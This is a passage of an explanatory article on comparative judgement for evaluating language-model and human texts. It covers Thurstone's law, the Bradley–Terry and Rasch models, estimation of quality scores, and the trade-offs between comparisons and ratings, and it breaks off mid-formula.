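# Comparative judgement of language-model outputs: forced choices, rankings and scaled scores

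## What comparative judgement is and what it produces

Comparative judgement measures the quality of texts by asking judges which of two texts is better. A statistical model then uses many such choices to place every text on one scale. Schools and exam boards have used the method on essays, and researchers use it on translations, legal drafting and chatbot answers, where nobody can write an answer key in advance.

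Suppose five language models each summarise the same eight reports, giving an evaluator forty summaries. No summary is the correct one, so the evaluator has to ask people for their opinion. A judge could read one summary and rate how good it is from 1 to 7, or read two and say which is better.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used both questions on model-written summaries of Reddit posts. For the 1-to-7 question about overall quality, the instructions described three points on the scale: 1 for a terrible summary, 4 for a passable one with much room for improvement, and 7 for an excellent one. For the comparison, judges picked the better of two summaries of the same post. They were given a list of qualities to weigh, from faithfulness to the essence of the post at the top to style at the bottom, but no rule for trading one against another.

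The 1-to-7 question gives the evaluator forty scores per judge. Each score can be interpreted on its own, so the evaluator can average them or count the 7s. In the Reddit study, 45% of the summaries from the larger model trained on human feedback scored 7 out of 7, compared with 23% of the summaries people had written. However, a harsh judge may give a 4 to the same text that a lenient judge gives a 6.

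The comparison question produces a list of records, each showing which two summaries a judge saw and which one the judge chose. A judge's harshness doesn't affect the choice, because the same judge assesses both texts. As Bramley (2007) puts it in *Paired comparison methods*, only the relative merit of the two matters. But a single choice shows only which text the judge preferred, not by how much or whether either text is any good.

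Repeated judgements help show how wide the gap in quality is. If all seven judges prefer the same summary, the gap is probably wide, and if they split four to three, it is probably narrow. Stiennon and colleagues give an example of a four-to-three split between two summaries of a post by a nervous bride-to-be. One summary covered more of the post but misstated her doubts, and the other was accurate but missed the point. The near-even split may mean that the summaries were about equally good, or that some judges cared more about accuracy and others about coverage, and the count alone is not enough to tell which.

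### The basic terms

A *rating* is a number or category that a judge gives one text on its own. A *rubric* is a written list of criteria or levels that a judge uses to score a text. The descriptions of 1, 4 and 7 above are a rubric of levels. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers scored model-written legal work with rubrics of criteria. Under these rubrics, a text gained points for particular elements of structure, style and substance and lost points for faults such as invented or irrelevant material.

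A *forced choice* is a comparison in which the judge must pick one text and cannot declare a tie. For example, *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (2024) instructed judges, "Please choose the better summary, A or B." Many other comparisons allow ties. *SCURank* (2026), a study of summarisation, had annotators rate two summaries on five-point scales and then name the one they preferred overall, with a tie as a possible outcome.

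*Comparative judgement*, in the strict sense, means collecting many choices between texts and fitting a scale to them. The choices are usually holistic. Leech and Chambers (2022), in *How do judges in Comparative Judgement exercises make their judgements?*, describe judges as relying on an internal sense of what better work looks like.

A text or model's *win rate* is the share of its comparisons that it wins. *EvalAssist* (2025), a software tool that uses a language model as the judge, compares every output with every other and ranks them by win rate. Forty summaries make 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs, and each summary appears in 39 of them. Human judges will rarely compare that many, and when they judge only some of the pairs, win rates can mislead. A summary that won six of ten comparisons against weak opponents may well be worse than one that won five of ten against strong opponents. Comparative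 judgement therefore estimates each text's position from its wins and losses and the positions of its opponents. It usually does this with the Bradley–Terry model, and the position the model assigns to a text is the text's *quality estimate*.

Thurstone set out the theory of comparative judgement in 1927 in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, a work of psychology that included handwriting and English composition among the theory's applications. AQA's *Comparative Judgement* (2023), an explainer from an English exam board, illustrates the idea with height: people guess a stranger's height badly but can nearly always tell which of two strangers is taller. The method entered educational assessment in the 1990s, first in language testing and then, as *Rank ordering and paired comparisons* recounts, in checks on whether different exam boards were applying the same standard. Companies such as No More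 Marking now run it for schools. In research on text generation, most human evaluations used either rating scales or rankings by about 2010, according to the history in *NLG Evaluation* (2026). *Chatbot Arena* (2024) then brought paired comparison to chat models on a large scale, with a public website where visitors vote between two answers.

### Three kinds of result

An evaluation of the forty summaries could produce a rank order, a set of scaled scores, or a judgement of each summary against a fixed standard.

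A rank order lists the texts from best to worst but does not show how far apart they are in quality. A *scaled score* is a quality estimate converted to a convenient range, such as 0 to 100, and it does show these gaps. If the summaries ranked 1, 2 and 3 had scores of 82, 80 and 51, the scores would show that the first two were nearly equal and the third was much weaker.

The range itself is a human decision. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models represent the past, scores a new answer by comparing it with a set of anchor answers, some right and some wrong. It then moves the right answer to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, to bring the scores into line with other parts of the benchmark. A score of 0.9 therefore does not mean "90% correct", and a summary's score of 82 out of 100 does not mean "82% correct" unless someone has tied the number to something outside the exercise.

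Deciding whether a summary is good enough to publish, or whether an essay deserves a pass, means judging it against a fixed standard. Choices between texts cannot supply that verdict by themselves, since the best of forty summaries may still be bad. In some evaluations, judges give verdicts directly. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, describes one in which ten creative writers applied fourteen yes-or-no tests to 48 stories.

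Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, express the difference in a small model. A voter on Chatbot Arena sees two answers of perceived quality *q*<sub>a</sub> and *q*<sub>b</sub>, and has a threshold *r* that an answer must reach to be acceptable. The site offers four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The voter presses "both are bad" when the larger of *q*<sub>a</sub> and *q*<sub>b</sub> falls below *r*. Which answer is better depends only on whether *q*<sub>a</sub> exceeds *q*<sub>b</sub>, not on *r*.

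Voters' verdicts on quality can change while their preferences between models stay the same. Chen and colleagues analysed about 1.26 million blind votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In the fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Yet in 2024, when most of the voting took place, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. The rise in "both are bad" votes remained after controls for prompts and changes to the website, so the most likely explanation is that voters came to expect more. An evaluator who tracked only those votes would have concluded that the models were getting worse.

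Comparisons can still support a verdict if the evaluator includes a standard among the items compared, for example a summary that editors have already accepted as just good enough. Exam boards do something similar across years. AQA used comparative judgement to confirm that the grade boundaries in two sittings of an English exam were set at similar standards.

### The question and the result are separate decisions

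Asking judges either to rate outputs or to compare them can produce choices, rankings or scaled scores.

Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, derived comparisons from ordinary marks. Seventeen examiners had each given the same 150 exam essays a mark out of 40. For each pair of essays used in a real comparative judgement exercise, the researchers took one examiner's marks and recorded the essay with the higher mark as the winner, choosing at random when the marks were equal. They then fitted a scale in the usual way. The resulting scores correlated with the pupils' other English results about as well as the scores from the real comparisons did, although these examiners had never compared two essays.

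Rankings convert to pairwise results just as easily. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) asked judges to rate six summaries of a document from 1 to 5 on four qualities and to rank all six overall. Each ranking gave fifteen pairwise results, from which the researchers computed win rates. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) instead turned comparisons into scores, without fitting a scale. A translation received two penalty points if it was much worse than the other, one if it was worse, and none if the two were similar.

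| Question put to the judge | To get a rank order | To get a scaled score | To get a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How good is this, from 1 to 7?" | Sort by average rating | Average the ratings, or fit a model that corrects for harsh and lenient judges | Set a level in advance and see which texts reach it |
| "Which of these two is better?" | Sort by quality estimate, or by win rate if every text met every other | Fit the Bradley–Terry model and convert the estimates | Include a text of known standing, or set a cut-off on the fitted scale |

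A ranking is enough for an evaluator to pick one of forty summaries to publish, but deciding whether any of them is fit to publish requires a standard, whichever question the judges answer. The evaluator should therefore decide how the result will be used before choosing the question.

### Scoring texts and scoring models

The evaluator may be comparing the forty summaries only to decide which of the five models to use. Each summary is then a sample of what its model can do. For this reason, the machine-translation study distinguishes a segment score, for one passage, from a system score, which averages over all the passages a system translated. Similarly, in the exam studies that Bramley reviews, judges compared individual scripts, and researchers then compared the average position of the scripts from each exam board.

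A model's result can be calculated by averaging the quality estimates of its texts, but AI evaluations more commonly treat each choice as a contest between two models and ignore which texts were compared. Stiennon and colleagues scored each model by the share of its summaries that judges preferred to the human-written ones. A small model trained on human feedback reached 61%, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had learned only from human-written examples. For *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, experts compared unlabelled pieces of work, and the paper reported how often each model's work beat a human professional's.

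A model's overall result can be a poor guide to any one of its texts. Liu and colleagues found that human summaries had win rates of 0.66 to 0.90 against five leading models of spring 2026, across 1,820 sets of summaries. The human writers were clearly ahead as a group, but the models still won between about a tenth and a third of the contests, so a reader with a single pair could not safely assume that the human summary was better.

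The two aims also need different comparisons. If judges compare only summaries of the same report, the forty summaries give ten pairs per report and eighty in all. Those eighty pairs are enough to put the five models on one scale, because each model is paired with every other model eight times. Putting all forty summaries on one scale would also require comparisons across reports, because otherwise no choice connects summaries of different reports. Judges would then have to decide whether one summary serves its report better than another serves a different report, which is a harder question.

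Eight reports are also very few for choosing between models. *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?* (2024) drew repeated samples of different sizes from human preferences between news summaries. The order of the models by win rate stayed the same in samples of 50, but not always in samples of 25. Hiring more judges for the same eight reports would make the scores for the forty summaries more precise, but it would do little to show how the models would handle a new report.

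## How choices become scores: Thurstone's model and its descendants

Estimating quality from choices requires an explanation of why judges disagree with each other and with themselves. If every judge always picked the better text, the choices would show the order of the texts but not how far apart they are in quality. Thurstone's idea was to estimate those distances from the disagreements.

The idea came out of Thurstone's teaching. In *The Measurement of Value*, he recalled replacing the usual classroom question, which of two weights is heavier, with livelier ones, such as which of two offences is more serious. The answers gave a table of the proportions of students who chose each item over every other. Thurstone wanted a theory that fitted the whole table, so that he could work out a few missing proportions from the rest.

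### Impressions that vary

In his 1927 paper, Thurstone assumed that each time a judge looks at a text, the judge forms an impression of how good it is. He called this impression the *discriminal process*, a deliberately neutral name, since the theory works the same way whether the process is mental, neural or chemical.

The impression a text makes varies from one reading to the next. A judge may think slightly better of a summary in the morning than after lunch. Over many readings, the impressions cluster around a central value, which is the text's position on the scale. Their standard deviation is the text's *discriminal dispersion*.

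When a judge compares texts A and B, each produces an impression, and the judge picks the text with the higher one. A nearly always wins if its position is far above B's, because the two sets of impressions hardly overlap, but B often wins if the positions are close. Nobody can observe a single text's impressions directly. Thurstone's *A Mental Unit of Measurement* points out that every recorded judgement mixes the variation of at least two impressions. The law of comparative judgement uses the proportion of comparisons that A wins to calculate the distance between A's and B's positions.

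The conversion works as follows. The impressions of each text follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, so the difference between A's impression and B's does too. The average difference is the distance between the two positions, and A wins whenever the difference is above zero. A's share of the wins therefore shows how many standard deviations the average lies above zero. Statisticians call that number the *normal deviate* of the proportion. It is 0 for a proportion of 50%, 1 for 84% and 2 for about 98%. Multiplying it by the standard deviation of the difference gives the distance:

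*S*<sub>A</sub> − *S*<sub>B</sub> = *x*<sub>AB</sub> × √(σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>² − 2*r*σ<sub>A</sub>σ<sub>B</sub>)

Here *S*<sub>A</sub> and *S*<sub>B</sub> are the positions of the texts, *x*<sub>AB</sub> is the normal deviate of the proportion preferring A, σ<sub>A</sub> and σ<sub>B</sub> are the dispersions, and *r* is the correlation between the two impressions in the same judgement.

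### The assumptions behind Case V

In this general form the law has too many unknowns to be usable, because each new pair of texts adds one proportion but also a new correlation to estimate. Thurstone therefore described five cases, each with stronger assumptions than the one before.

Case I covers a single judge who compares every pair many times, and it assumes that *r* is the same for all pairs. With five texts there are ten proportions and nine unknowns, so five is the smallest number of texts for which the equations can be solved.

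Case II replaces the single judge with a group of judges who each compare every pair once. This requires assuming that the group's impressions are normally distributed, which Thurstone thought safe only if the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features of the work. A single judge's impressions are normal by definition, because Thurstone defined the scale as the spacing that makes them so.

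Case III assumes that *r*, the correlation between a judge's impressions of the two texts, is zero. A judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both texts, which makes the correlation positive, while contrast between the texts pushes the impressions apart and makes it negative. Thurstone considered zero a safe assumption for complex specimens such as handwriting. Case IV adds the assumption that the dispersions are roughly similar, and Case V assumes they are all equal.

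Under Case V the whole square root is the same for every pair, so it can serve as the unit of measurement, and the law shrinks to:

*S*<sub>A</sub> − *S*<sub>B</sub> = *x*<sub>AB</sub>

The distance between two texts is now just the normal deviate of the proportion preferring one of them. (Thurstone took the dispersion of a single text as the unit, which multiplies every distance by 1.41 and changes nothing else.)

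Thurstone recommended this version for "rather coarse scaling" and warned against assuming equal dispersions without an experimental test. Bramley observes that Thurstone nonetheless seems to have used it more than any other version, and most later work on comparative judgement is also based on it.

*Equally Often Noticed Differences*, also by Thurstone, gives an example in which Case V gets the distances wrong. Handwriting specimen B beats A in 71% of judgements, and C beats B in 71%, so Case V would make the two distances equal. But the dispersion grows by half from A to B and again from B to C, which makes the distance from B to C one and a half times the distance from A to B. A similar error could occur with the forty summaries if judges disagreed more about the ambitious ones than the plain ones.

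### Three texts on one scale

Suppose judges prefer summary A to summary B in 76% of comparisons and B to C in 69%, but nobody has yet compared A with C.

The normal deviate of 76% is 0.71 and that of 69% is 0.50. Distances on a single scale add, so A is about 1.20 units above C. A deviate of 1.20 corresponds to a proportion of 88.5%, which is how often A should beat C and is the entry that was erased from the table.

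The prediction also makes the theory testable. Suppose judges then compare A with C directly, and A wins only 60% of the time. The deviate of 60% is 0.25, so this comparison puts A 0.25 units above C. The comparisons with B put A 1.20 units above C, and no placement of the three on a line fits both distances.

Unequal dispersions would not explain the observed 60%. If A and C varied a lot from one viewing to the next and B hardly varied, Thurstone's general law would predict that A beats C about 80% of the time instead of 88.5%. But no combination of dispersions and correlations can bring the prediction below 69%, the smaller of the two proportions used to calculate it. The 60% therefore suggests that judges did not use the same scale for every comparison. Perhaps A is fuller than B and B is fuller than C, but A contains an error that judges notice only when they see it beside the short,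 accurate C.

The other explanation is chance, which is more plausible the fewer comparisons there were. If each percentage came from about ten comparisons, the gap between 60% and the prediction would be only about 1.3 standard errors, which is unremarkable. With a hundred comparisons of each pair, it would be more than four standard errors.

Thurstone ran this kind of check on a full table in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*. He asked 239 Chicago undergraduates to choose between 21 nationalities and ethnic groups in all 210 pairs. He placed the groups on a Case V scale, then used the scale to calculate what proportion of students should have preferred one group to the other in each pair. The calculated and observed proportions differed by 3 percentage points on average. The form also repeated 21 of the pairs, and the students' two sets of answers differed by 1.9 points,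 so ordinary inconsistency accounts for part of the misfit.

The worst fit, at 6 points, was for Jews. They made up 15% of the students, and prejudice against them was common among the rest, so Thurstone suspected that attitudes formed two clusters instead of one bell curve. He had warned of such split groups when he described Case II. A summary in a style that half the judges love and half dislike would cause the same problem.

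### The Bradley–Terry model

Most comparative judgement software now uses a slightly different curve. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, replaces the normal distribution with the logistic one. The probability that A beats B becomes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*S*<sub>A</sub> − *S*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

The same equation is simpler in terms of odds. If A wins 76 comparisons for every 24 it loses, its odds of winning are 76/24, or 3.17. The model makes the natural logarithm of those odds equal to the distance between the texts:

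ln(odds that A beats B) = *S*<sub>A</sub> − *S*<sub>B</sub>

The unit of this scale is the *logit*, short for log-odds unit. A text one logit ahead of another should win about 73% of their comparisons, a text two logits ahead 88%, and a text three logits ahead 95%.

In the example, A is ln(3.17) = 1.15 logits above B. B's odds against C are 69/31, or 2.23, which puts B 0.80 logits above C. A is therefore 1.95 logits above C and should beat it 87.6% of the time, compared with 88.5% under Case V. The two predictions are close because, as Andrich notes in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling*, the normal and logistic curves never differ by as much as one percentage point once the units are matched. Analysts prefer the logistic curve because it is easier to work with.

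Bradley and Terry's model describes how likely one item is to beat another, without a theory of the impressions behind the choice. People who doubt Thurstone's psychology can therefore still use it, and those comparing chatbots or football teams often need only this description.

### The link to Rasch measurement

Reports on comparative judgement often say that the analyst used a "Rasch model". The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch devised the model around 1960 for ordinary tests. In his model, the log-odds that a pupil answers a question correctly equal the pupil's ability minus the question's difficulty. The equation has the same form as Bradley–Terry, with a pupil and a question in place of two texts.

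Andrich's 1978 paper showed that the logistic form of Case V follows from Rasch's model. If a pupil gets exactly one of two questions right, the odds under Rasch's model that it was the first question depend only on the difference in difficulty between the two. The pupil's ability cancels out, leaving the same equation as the logistic form of Case V.

In a paired comparison, the judge's severity cancels out in a similar way. The model treats a judge's impression of text A as the text's position, minus the judge's severity, plus random error. The impression of text B contains the same severity, so subtracting one impression from the other removes it. In a test, the analyst has to remove the pupil's ability statistically, whereas in comparative judgement the design removes the judge's severity before any analysis begins. Andrich adds that this helps to explain why Thurstone got good results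 with *r* at zero, since much of the correlation he worried about came from the judge's mood, which cancels.

A judge's severity cancels out of a comparison only if it applies equally to both texts. If one judge cares about accuracy and another about coverage, they see different distances between the same texts, and subtraction doesn't remove that difference. Statistical models with a separate parameter for each judge can account for some of these differences, and they matter more when language models do some of the judging.

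Andrich also concluded from the cancelling that, if the model holds, groups of judges who differ in severity should produce the same relative positions. He called this a hypothesis that needs checking. The informative check uses groups that differ systematically, because two random halves of one panel should agree anyway. He cites a study by Wainer, Fairbank and Hough of events that force people to change their lives. Four community groups had responded to the events one at a time, and 51 had equivalent relative positions in every group. Two groups of students then compared five of the 51 in pairs. The positions from the two methods matched after adjustment for zero point and unit.

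### Finding the estimates

With three texts, the positions can be calculated directly from the proportions, but this doesn't work with hundreds of texts and patchy data. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, had 23 judges make about 150 comparisons each among 564 geography essays. That is roughly 3,450 comparisons for 158,766 possible pairs, so most pairs were never compared, and hardly any were compared often enough to give a usable proportion.

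The standard solution is *maximum likelihood*: find the positions under which the choices that judges actually made would have been most probable. For the Bradley–Terry model, this happens when every text's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Whitehouse and Pollitt describe a loop that gets there:

1. Give every text a provisional position, for example zero.
2. Use the positions to calculate each text's chance of winning each comparison it took part in, and add up the chances. The total is its expected wins.
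3. Compare the expected wins with the observed wins. Move a text up if it won more than expected and down if it won fewer.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the expected and observed wins agree.

As an example of the loop, suppose judges compare each pair among A, B and C a hundred times. A beats B 76 times, B beats C 69 times and A beats C 88 times. In each round below, a text's position moves by its observed wins minus its expected wins, divided by the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over its comparisons, where *p* is its current chance of winning each one. After each round, all three positions shift by the same amount so that they average zero, which doesn't change any prediction.

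| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed wins, out of 200 | 164 | 93 | 43 |
| Starting positions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected wins | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Positions after one update | 1.28 | −0.14 | −1.14 |
| Expected wins | 172 | 93 | 35 |
| Positions after two updates | 0.94 | −0.11 | −0.83 |
| Expected wins | 159 | 93 | 47 |
| Final positions | 1.05 | −0.12 | −0.93 |
| Expected wins | 164 | 93 | 43 |

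The first update overshoots, the second overcorrects, and after a few more rounds the positions settle, with A 1.16 logits above B and B 0.81 above C. These distances are close to those from the separate proportions but not identical, because the positions have to fit all three results together.

The loop uses only each text's total wins and the list of opponents it faced, not which of those opponents it beat. If two texts each face the same strong opponent and the same weak one, and each wins once, they get the same score. A text that beat the strong opponent but lost to the weak one has both a surprising win and a surprising defeat, and under the model these offset each other. The analyst does take such surprises into account when checking the fit of the data.

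### Unbeaten texts, separate groups and the zero point

A text that wins every comparison has no finite estimate. Suppose a text beats ten opponents, all at 0 logits. The chance of ten straight wins would be 28% if the text stood at 2 logits, 83% at 4 logits and 98% at 6 logits. The probability keeps rising with the text's position, so there is no best value and the loop keeps raising the estimate without limit. Likewise, the estimate for a text that loses every comparison falls without limit. Bramley notes that nobody can tell whether such a text is just off the end of the scale or a long way off.

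Thurstone, working with proportions, discarded any above 97% or below 3% as too unreliable. Modern programs often set the unbeaten text aside, fit the rest and then extrapolate a value for it. Others add a penalty that pulls extreme estimates towards the middle and keeps them finite. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, found that the most common penalty can bias the estimates substantially when software chooses each new pair based on earlier results. The score of an unbeaten text therefore depends a good deal on the software, and is best read as "at least this high".

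The pairs must also form a connected network. Bramley (2010), in *Locating objects on a latent trait using Rasch analysis of experts’ judgments*, explains that each text must be linked to every other, either directly or through a chain of intermediate texts. Judges need not compare A with C if they have compared both with B. But if they compare the forty summaries only within the same report, nothing links the eight groups, and an analyst could move any group up or down the scale without changing any predicted choice.

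Comparisons between two groups of texts need to include at least one win for each group. If the first group wins them all, the gap between the groups has no finite estimate, for the same reason that a single unbeaten text has no finite score.

Even in a well-connected network, the zero point is arbitrary, because adding 5 to every position leaves the differences, and therefore the predictions, unchanged. Programs usually set the average text to zero. Thurstone chose "American", the group his students liked best, as zero, which made every other value negative. So a quality estimate of 0 does not mean that a text is worthless, and an estimate of 2 does not mean that it is twice as good as a text at 1. Converting the estimates to scaled scores moves the zero, but the new zero is also arbitrary.

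### What the model adds to a count of wins

Counting wins is a simpler alternative to fitting a model. When every text has been compared with every other equally often, both methods give the same order, and Bramley considers a plain table of results nearly as informative as the analysis. In a less complete design, the model's correction for the strength of opponents may matter. Jones (2025), in *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics*, reanalysed published studies using raw scores in place of model estimates. The raw scores made the results less reliable and less valid in about one fifth of cases. That is a good reason to fit the model, which takes almost no effort once the data exist, but in most of those studies the simple count did about as well.

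The model estimates how far apart the items are as well as their order. It treats a judge's surprising choice as an expected kind of error with a calculable probability, so one odd result doesn't overturn the ranking.

It also gives each estimate a standard error, which depends on how many comparisons the text took part in and how close they were. If the opponents' positions are taken as known, the standard error is roughly one divided by the square root of the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over those comparisons, where *p* is the probability that the text wins. An even comparison adds 0.25 to the sum, and one with a 95% favourite adds less than 0.05. Twenty comparisons against equals therefore give a standard error of about 0.45 logits, and twenty against opponents the text should beat 95% of the time give about 1.03. Researchers long lacked a method for calculating such errors for Thurstone's own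 Case V, and *Louis Leon Thurstone in Monte Carlo* used simulated experiments to estimate them.

Finally, unlike a count of wins, the model can fail to fit the data. Good fit shows that the choices are consistent with one scale, but not that the texts differ on it. Whitehouse and Pollitt are therefore too optimistic when they list as an advantage that the model fails, and produces no scale, if judges disagree about what good work is. Bramley cites work by Wood, published in 1978, showing that random choices can fit a Rasch model quite well. If every judge tosses a coin, the model places all the texts close together and correctly predicts that each will win about half the time. An evaluator also needs to check scale separation reliability, which measures how much of the spread in the estimates is more than error, and statistics such as infit, which help identify judges or texts that depart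 from the model.

### Is it an interval scale?

On an *interval scale*, equal differences in the numbers stand for equal differences in the thing measured. In Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. Whitehouse and Pollitt state that comparative judgement yields such a scale. Researchers have argued for decades over whether it does, mostly in debates about mental tests, but the same arguments apply equally to Bradley–Terry estimates.

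Bramley's careful version of the claim is that the scale is equal-interval in the sense that a given gap in logits corresponds to the same odds of winning anywhere on it. If A is one logit above B, and Y is one logit above Z at the bottom of the range, A should beat B as often as Y beats Z. This is true as long as the model fits.

Wright, a prominent advocate of Rasch measurement, went further. He argued that responses can show an additive structure just as good for measuring as that of length, which people can see by laying rods end to end, provided that the outcomes depend mainly on a simple combination of two quantities, such as a person's ability and a question's difficulty. He found the same idea in Thurstone's law and in Bradley and Terry's work. In the three-text example, the distance from A to C has to equal the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Judges could have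 made choices that broke this rule, which a ranking alone does not imply.

Thurstone thought that even the shape of the curve could be tested. He reported that the predicted proportions are badly wrong if one assumes that impressions spread evenly across a range instead of clustering in a bell curve. But similar curves, such as the normal and the logistic, fit the data almost equally well, so the fit can't show which is right, even though they give different estimates of large gaps. If A beats some text D in 99% of comparisons, the gap between A and D is 3.3 times the gap between A and B on the normal scale and 4.0 times on the logistic one.

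The psychologist Joel Michell has made the best-known case against assuming that mental attributes are quantities. In *Is psychometrics pathological science*, Michell (2008) argues that psychometrics, the field that builds such scales, takes this assumption for granted and has no method for telling a quantity from an attribute that can only be ranked. He calls this pathological because he thinks the field's habits of thought discourage anyone from questioning the assumption.

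Algebra supports his worry about what the model leaves open. The Bradley–Terry model has an equivalent form in which each text has a strength, and a text's chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If C has a strength of 1, B 2.2 and A 7.0, the model predicts exactly the same choices as it does with the logits. But the gap between A and B is about one and a half times the gap between B and C when measured in logits, and about four times as large when measured in strengths. No set of choices, however large, could show which version has the intervals right, because both fit equally well.

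Michell's other argument is known as the Rasch paradox. According to *IRT Measurement Models for Conjoint Analysis*, reducing error normally makes a measurement more precise, but under the Rasch model, removing all the error would make it much less precise. In comparative judgement, if perfect judges preferred A to B every time and B to C every time, no proportion would lie between 0% and 100%, so the distances would disappear and only the order would remain. If the distances exist only because judges make mistakes, it is hard to see them as distances in the quality of the texts. In *The Rasch paradox, conjoint measurement, and psychometrics* (2014), Michell defended the paradox as genuine against critics who had denied it, and sketched an argument that the attributes tests assess are not quantitative.

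Supporters reply in two ways. One reply is that the model requires less of the attribute than Michell supposes. When Ward suggested that Rasch measures may be useless if the attribute is not a quantity to begin with, Linacre answered that an order is enough, because once people can say that one thing has more of an attribute than another, that sense of "more" defines the variable. The other reply is that the issue is partly philosophical. Borsboom and Zand Scholten (2008), in *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics*, accept that fitting a Rasch model does not automatically produce measurement in the strict sense, but hold that it could in principle, depending on what one is willing to count as an empirical relation between objects.

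Thurstone claimed less for his scale than many of his successors did. He called it "at best an artificial construct", and in a passage that Bramley quotes he denied that a position on it is a quantity or a sum of units. He wrote that perceived qualities become measurable through the probability that a given stimulus will evoke each of them. On that understanding, the distance between two texts depends on how much the impressions they evoke overlap, which largely resolves the Rasch paradox. The scale measures how well these judges can distinguish the texts, and the distance between texts they distinguish perfectly cannot be measured.

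For an evaluator, the safest reading is that a gap in logits describes the odds of one output being chosen over another, to the extent that the model fits. The claim that equal gaps represent equal differences in quality has no comparable support, and there is some reason to doubt it for writing. A poor summary may become passable by losing its errors, and a good one may become excellent by gaining insight. It is not obvious what it would mean for those improvements to be the same size.

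The answer does not affect the order of the texts, but it can affect averages. An evaluator who averages the quality estimates of each model's summaries treats a logit at the bottom of the scale as equal to a logit at the top, and two models with similar averages could swap ranks if the scores were strengths instead. The same concern arises when schools are judged by their pupils' gains, because pupils start at different points on the scale. *Test Scaling and Value Added* (2012) reviews the question for researchers who use test scores in this way and finds the literature confusing and contradictory.

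### A unit that depends on the judges and the texts

A logit may not mean the same thing in one exercise as in another, even if we accept the intervals within each. This problem comes from Case V, where the unit is the spread of the judges' impressions. As Bramley explains, two texts that are far apart but produce widely varying impressions give the same proportion of wins as two texts that are close together and produce steady ones. Because the proportion of wins does not distinguish these situations, the analysis fixes the unit by setting the amount of variation to 1.

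Suppose that casual readers prefer summary A to summary B in 76% of comparisons, and experienced editors prefer it in 90%. The readers' choices put A 1.15 logits ahead, and the editors' choices put it 2.20 ahead. The summaries are the same, but the editors discriminate between them more consistently, which stretches the scale. The texts can have a similar effect, because fine distinctions are easier to make in some sets of texts than in others.

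The preferences of Thurstone's students covered a range of nearly six units, and he suggested that a group whose preferences covered only three would be more tolerant. A narrow range is harder to interpret with summaries, since it could mean that the models write about equally well or that the judges were careless.

Evaluators who want to compare exercises therefore include anchor texts, whose positions they know from an earlier exercise. One anchor text is enough to align the zero points. With two or more, evaluators can also check whether the unit has changed, because the distance between the anchor texts should be the same in both exercises. If it isn't, they can rescale one set of scores to match the other, but Bramley advises against this without a theoretical reason to expect the units to differ.

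## Choosing between comparisons and ratings

Ratings record more information than choices do, so an evaluator needs a reason to prefer comparisons. The usual reason is that ratings are noisier, because judges differ in how harsh they are and how they interpret the scale. Comparisons are worth using if they remove enough of this noise, or save enough time, to make up for the information they leave out.

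### What a comparison gives up

Thurstone's Case V gives a rough estimate of how much information is lost by comparing texts instead of rating them. Suppose a judge's impression of a text varies with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge can report the impression exactly as a number. One rating then locates the text with a standard error of 1. A comparison shows only which of two impressions was higher, and the judge's impression of the opponent varies too. If the opponents' positions are known, reaching the same standard error takes about 3.1 comparisons against equal opponents, 4.6 against opponents that the text beats 84% of the time, and 15 against opponents that it beats 98% of the time.

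Each comparison counts towards two texts, so 3.1 comparisons per text means about 1.6 judging tasks per text. If a comparison takes as long as a rating, comparing is more efficient only when the variance of the ratings' noise is more than about 1.6 times that of the impressions. If a comparison takes half as long, comparing is more efficient even when ratings add no noise of their own.

Differences in harshness between judges add noise when different judges rate different summaries, because a summary can score low just from being assigned to harsh judges. If every judge rates all forty summaries, a harsh judge lowers every average by the same amount, so the summaries keep their order.

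*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) measured the noise in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each experiment had 100 participants. Some gave numbers, such as the distance between two American cities or the number of spelling mistakes in a paragraph. Others saw the same items in pairs and said which number was larger.

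The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher. Direct comparisons had fewer errors than these in all seven experiments, and participants finished them faster. The error rates would have been about the same if people compared two items by estimating each one and subtracting. For distances, the error rate was 17% with comparisons and 46% with numbers. The gap was much smaller in the tasks closest to judging text, at 40% against 46% for spelling mistakes and 29% against 31% for the quality of advertising taglines. The taglines had no right answer, so for them the researchers counted disagreements between participants.

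Fewer errors per answer do not settle the matter, because each comparison also contains less information. Shah and colleagues therefore modelled both formats. Suppose *d* texts receive *n* judgements in total, spread evenly. If a rating equals the text's quality plus a random error with variance σ<sub>c</sub>², the average squared error of the estimated qualities is:

*d*σ<sub>c</sub>² / *n*

For comparisons under Case V, with an error variance of σ<sub>o</sub>², they proved that the best achievable figure lies between two limits:

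0.0008κ × *d*σ<sub>o</sub>² / *n*  and  (5/κ²) × *d*σ<sub>o</sub>² / *n*

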